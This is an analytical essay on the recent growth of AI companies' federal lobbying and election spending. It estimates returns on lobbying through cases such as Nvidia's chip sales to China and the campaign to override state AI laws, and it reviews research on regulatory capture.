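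Lobbying totals can also be too low. Contributions.fyi shows Meta spending only $3.4 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about an eighth of the usual figure, probably because it counts the outside firms' reports and leaves out Meta's own. If so, adding the outside firms' reports to Meta's own would overstate its spending by only 13 percent. Double counting distorts the figures more for young companies, which rely more on outside firms while they build their own lobbying staff.

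If POGO's third-quarter total is too high by the same proportion as its second-quarter total, the three companies spent about $5.4 million. The 23 percent growth rate would not change, because the same error affects both quarters. Together the companies outspent Meta if they spent $7.5 million, but not if they spent $5.4 million.

### Spending that the reports leave out

Federal disclosure reports do not cover lobbying of state governments, though several states are writing their own AI laws. They also leave out advertising aimed at the public and grants for policy research. Trade associations file separately, so their work does not appear under any one company's name. The Data Center Coalition, which represents companies that build and use data centres, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

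Election spending is the largest omission from lobbying totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections. That is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025, though much of the money came from individuals and investors. Some of it went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and some to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

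The donors fund opposing sides. An OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors supplied much of the money for Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

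Paid for Politics' *AI & data centers* (2026) added up what each side had spent from election filings through 11 November 2026.

| | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting candidates | $27.9 million | $25.3 million |
| Opposing candidates | $8.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Total, after rounding | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Given to other political committees | $47.0 million | $4.3 million |

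Adding the last row to the totals risks another double count. Leading the Future's main committee spent nothing directly on candidates, while two affiliated committees, Think Big and American Mission, spent the whole $36.0 million. If the main committee funded them, part of the $47.0 million is money it passed to them, which is counted again in the $36.0 million.

Donations also exceed spending because the groups did not spend everything they raised. Leading the Future's network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. The network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this practice breaks disclosure rules.

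The two sides spent most heavily against each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Groups that want stronger AI regulation spent $15.0 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature, and groups that want less regulation spent $8.2 million opposing him. Bores lost the primary in June.

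## Whether high returns explain the growth of AI lobbying

Few people who write about AI lobbying cite the 2009 study. Its 22,000 percent figure appears mostly in general writing about money in politics. People have also cited it in online debates about AI policy work, but to argue instead that a small group of advocates could influence policy cheaply. *The Market for Political Influence* opens with the figure and examines how much of the economy companies devote to winning such gains.

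People who argue that high returns explain the growth of AI lobbying usually don't estimate those returns. Campaign Legal Center writes that the industry's spending on the incoming Trump administration brought clear "returns" in policy influence, and that the industry then turned to Congress. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists policies that the biggest spenders wanted and got. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026), an essay on how technology companies influence AI policy, gives spending totals but no estimate of returns. In Hillier's view, lobbyists can't dictate bills but can narrow the options lawmakers consider.

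### From high returns to higher spending

Spelled out, the argument is that lobbying pays very well, companies know this, and so they spend more on it.

There is fairly good evidence that lobbying often pays, though most estimates of the return are far below 22,000 percent. But these estimates are averages, and a high average return is no reason to spend more if the marginal return is low.

It is less clear how much companies know about the returns on their lobbying. They understand their own stakes better than outside researchers do, but they can't observe what would have happened without their lobbying either. Their budgets also don't suggest that they have all reached the same conclusion. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta, Alphabet, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD raised their lobbying budgets in 2025, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle spent slightly less than in 2024, and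 Qualcomm and Intel made substantial cuts.

The biggest problem with this explanation is that returns that were always high cannot account for a rise in spending. The 2009 study was published 14 years before OpenAI and Anthropic began paying for federal lobbying. Returns could explain the growth only if something had raised them.

### Anthropic's lobbying and its revenue

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its lobbying. The revenue figures in the table come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the lobbying figures for the first two rows come from the Washington Examiner and Issue One. The last row uses the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as an upper limit on Anthropic's.

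| | Revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.18 million | 0.084% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.97 million | 0.017% |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | less than $7.5 million | less than 0.044% |

Between the first two rows, revenue grew more than eightfold and lobbying spending grew by two-thirds. Even if Anthropic had done all three companies' lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, lobbying as a share of revenue would be about half what it was a year earlier. Sources disagree about how much Anthropic spent on lobbying in late 2025, but the share fell between the first two rows unless the true figure for that quarter was below $240,000. Anthropic had already spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

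These numbers are a stark example of the Tullock puzzle, the question of why companies spend so little on politics if it pays so well. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If every extra dollar of lobbying brought a net gain of $220, another $2.6 million would have erased the loss. Anthropic could afford that, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It probably didn't spend the money because nobody at the company expected a return anywhere near that large.

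The puzzle is smaller when election spending is counted. The $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action is about 0.12 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. That alone is more than twice the 0.05 percent that Bombardini and Trebbi found large companies spend on all political activity. Most of Anthropic's political spending doesn't go to lobbyists.

### What changed

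The explanation closest to the original argument is that AI companies have more to lose, which can raise the return on lobbying even if lobbyists become no more persuasive. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If lobbying cuts the chance of a harmful rule by 0.01 percentage points, it is worth $1,000 to a company the rule would cost $10 million, and $100,000 to a company it would cost $1 billion.

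But Google and Microsoft also have a great deal at stake in AI, and their lobbying spending has hardly changed. They may have moved lobbyists from other issues to AI, which a new company with no lobbyists cannot do, and the move would not appear in their disclosure reports.

The threat of regulation has grown too. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half aimed at reducing harms from AI. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) also reports dozens of bills in both chambers. Greta Joynes, whose lobbying firm represents Nvidia, told Bloomberg Government in late 2025 that AI had not come up in her work two years earlier but now came up every day.

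A count of bills is a rough measure of the threat, since most bills never become law. Lobbyists also draft some legislation, so more lobbying may lead to more bills as well as the reverse. Still, companies have to track proposals that could affect them, even those unlikely to pass.

Companies may also lobby to win government contracts. *The Market for Political Influence* finds that organisations that lobbied received $63 in federal contracts for every dollar they spent on lobbying between 2008 and 2014, and that defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin received over $600. This is a correlation, and companies whose main customer is the government would lobby heavily in any case. Companies also have to spend money to fulfil contracts, so at a profit margin of 10 percent, $63 in contracts yields $6.30 in profit. The figures end long before OpenAI and Anthropic started lobbying, so they can't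 show how much contracts contribute to the recent growth.

Some of the growth comes from companies setting up their lobbying operations. OpenAI reported three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics. OpenAI and Anthropic are both opening offices in Washington, according to AI Directory's summary of a New York Times report. According to Digi.no, lobbyists and political experts told the Financial Times that lobbying has increased because the industry faces more political fights and is building a more permanent presence in the capital.

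Start-up costs fit the pattern of growth well. Spending has risen fastest at companies new to Washington and has barely moved at most of those with established offices. Nvidia's spending jumped in 2025 and then levelled off, as expected once a company has hired its staff. If start-up costs were the whole explanation, growth at OpenAI and Anthropic should soon slow too. It had not slowed by the autumn of 2026, when the Project On Government Oversight found that the two companies and Nvidia together had spent 61 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

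Competition between AI companies could raise lobbying spending even if none of them gains from it. In a dispute worth $100 million, two companies might each have an even chance of winning. If each spends $5 million on lobbying and the efforts cancel out, their chances stay the same and each is $5 million poorer. But neither can safely stop alone, because the other would then be more likely to win. Their budgets would grow even though their combined return was minus 100 percent.

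It is hard to tell how far this has happened in AI. Hillier notes that AI companies fund both sides of the fight over regulation, but the clearest evidence is in election spending, not lobbying. In Kang's study of energy policy, only about a fifth of the effects cancelled out where both sides lobbied. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim overlooks Anthropic's $40 million, though the groups favouring lighter regulation did spend more on the 2026 elections.

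### What companies and their critics say

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz oppose state AI laws because they say a patchwork of rules would make compliance difficult. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 focused on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Lobbyists also sell information. Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at a firm that represents OpenAI, told Bloomberg Government that clients "want to be in the know" about Washington. A company that pays to learn early about a new rule may benefit a lot without changing it, and studies of policy outcomes would not capture that benefit.

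Critics say the industry is lobbying to hold off rules that the public wants. Steinhauser attributes the spending to Americans' demands for accountability and regulation. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry wants to drown out other voices, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Companies and critics disagree about whether the lobbying is good for the country, but both say the prospect of new rules is driving it.

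That prospect, the higher stakes and the start-up costs all fit the evidence better than a newly discovered high return. The three are hard to separate because they arrived together, between 2023 and 2026. A company with little to lose in Washington would probably not have opened an office there.

### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Nvidia's return on lobbying seems the easiest to estimate. For years the US government barred the company from selling its most advanced AI chips to China. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the ban cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales. In 2025 Nvidia raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump eased the ban in July and again in December.

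Dividing $50 billion by $4.9 million gives more than $10,000 for every dollar of lobbying, a return of about 1,020,000 percent. This estimate is 46 times the one for the tax holiday and has the same weaknesses.

The $50 billion overstates the benefit because it is sales, not profit. It is also an estimate of the sales Nvidia lost to the ban, not of those it made after the president eased it. Chinese customers had years to find other suppliers and might not come back. If Nvidia could already sell every chip it could make, each chip sold in China would leave one fewer for customers elsewhere.

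Other companies wanted the same change. AMD, which also sells AI chips, raised its lobbying budget in 2025. At a White House meeting on 10 December, technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools, according to Bloomberg Government. Nvidia and these other companies may have benefited from each other's lobbying.

The effect of the $4.9 million is even harder to estimate. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, and a president would probably agree to meet its chief executive whatever it paid its lobbyists. If Huang's meetings settled the matter, the decision was due mostly to his access, not to the lobbying budget. Money spent after July can't have influenced the July decision. The lobbyists may have mattered more in Congress, where lawmakers dropped limits on chip sales to China from the annual defence bill. Members of both parties still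 wanted those limits, so Nvidia might have to continue lobbying to keep what it had won.

The table shows how quickly the ratio falls under different assumptions. The profit margin and the changes in probability are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption | Expected gain | Gain per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying won the full $50 billion | $50 billion | $10,200 |
| Half of the sales are profit | $25 billion | $5,100 |
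| Half is profit, and lobbying raised the chance of easing by 1 percentage point | $250 million | $51 |
| Half is profit, and lobbying raised the chance by 0.02 percentage points | $5 million | $1 |

As with the tax holiday, lobbying needed to make only a tiny difference to pay for itself, so Nvidia's decision to lobby was probably sensible. But the case isn't evidence for any particular rate of return.

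People also pick this case because Nvidia won. Nvidia paid for lobbying in 2024 too, but the ban stayed in place. A fairer picture of AI lobbying has to include less successful campaigns.

### The campaign to override state AI laws

Several of the largest AI companies and investors want federal preemption, a national law or rule that overrides state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, allies of President Trump in Congress added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a Republican tax and spending bill. They removed the ban at the last minute after Republican senators objected, according to Bloomberg Government.

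The industry then spent more. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign by Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, in favour of federal instead of state regulation. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order helped the companies, but the department still has to win its cases and a later president can revoke the order, so a lasting national standard needs an act of Congress.

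By September 2026 the proposals in Congress to override state AI laws were still drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House version by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate version that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

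For companies that want light regulation, these terms are worse than those of 2025. The House draft offers three years of preemption instead of ten, and the Senate draft attaches serious federal obligations, even though AI companies' lobbying budgets grew in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies can reliably buy the policies they want. The lobbying may still have helped, because without it Congress might have offered no preemption at all.

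Nobody can calculate a return for the campaign from the disclosure reports. In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier searched them for lobbying on preemption and found that nearly all the filings from before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions. The reports also leave out most of what companies spend on politics. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* puts the large technology companies' spending on political influence during and since the 2024 elections at more than $1.1 billion, of which $314 million, or 28 percent, went to lobbying. Basing the return on the full $1.1 billion would overstate the campaign's cost, since much of that money had nothing to do with state AI laws.

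### Research on industry influence over AI rules

Researchers who study industry influence on AI policy often write about regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, even heavy lobbying is capture only if it makes policy worse.

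Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for companies that develop general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts said the industry affects policy through agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider. In 13, they named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Most were worried about industry influence but did not think the industry had yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place before most of the growth in lobbying, so opinions may have changed. The findings are also expert judgements, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that political influence is difficult to measure.

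In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 methods of capture, including lobbying, political contributions and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles.

That number depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had collected for a discussion of capture, but in only 3 percent of the other 75, which were Reuters articles on AI regulation that the team sampled from a systematic search. The labels also required much interpretation. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article chose exactly the same methods for 21 articles and agreed on none for 35. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. An article about a lobbying campaign counts the same whether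 or not the campaign changed a law.

Campaign groups also measure lobbying activity, but some draw conclusions about its effects. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI grew by nearly 170 percent in three years. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, concludes that lobbying against federal AI regulation "has worked", citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But an administration that already wanted light regulation might have written much the same plan without lobbying.

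To measure the effects of lobbying, researchers would have to study both the proposals that failed and those that passed, and who lobbied on each side, as Kang did for energy. The AI bills in the current Congress would provide enough cases to start with. Estimating what each bill was worth to each company would be harder.
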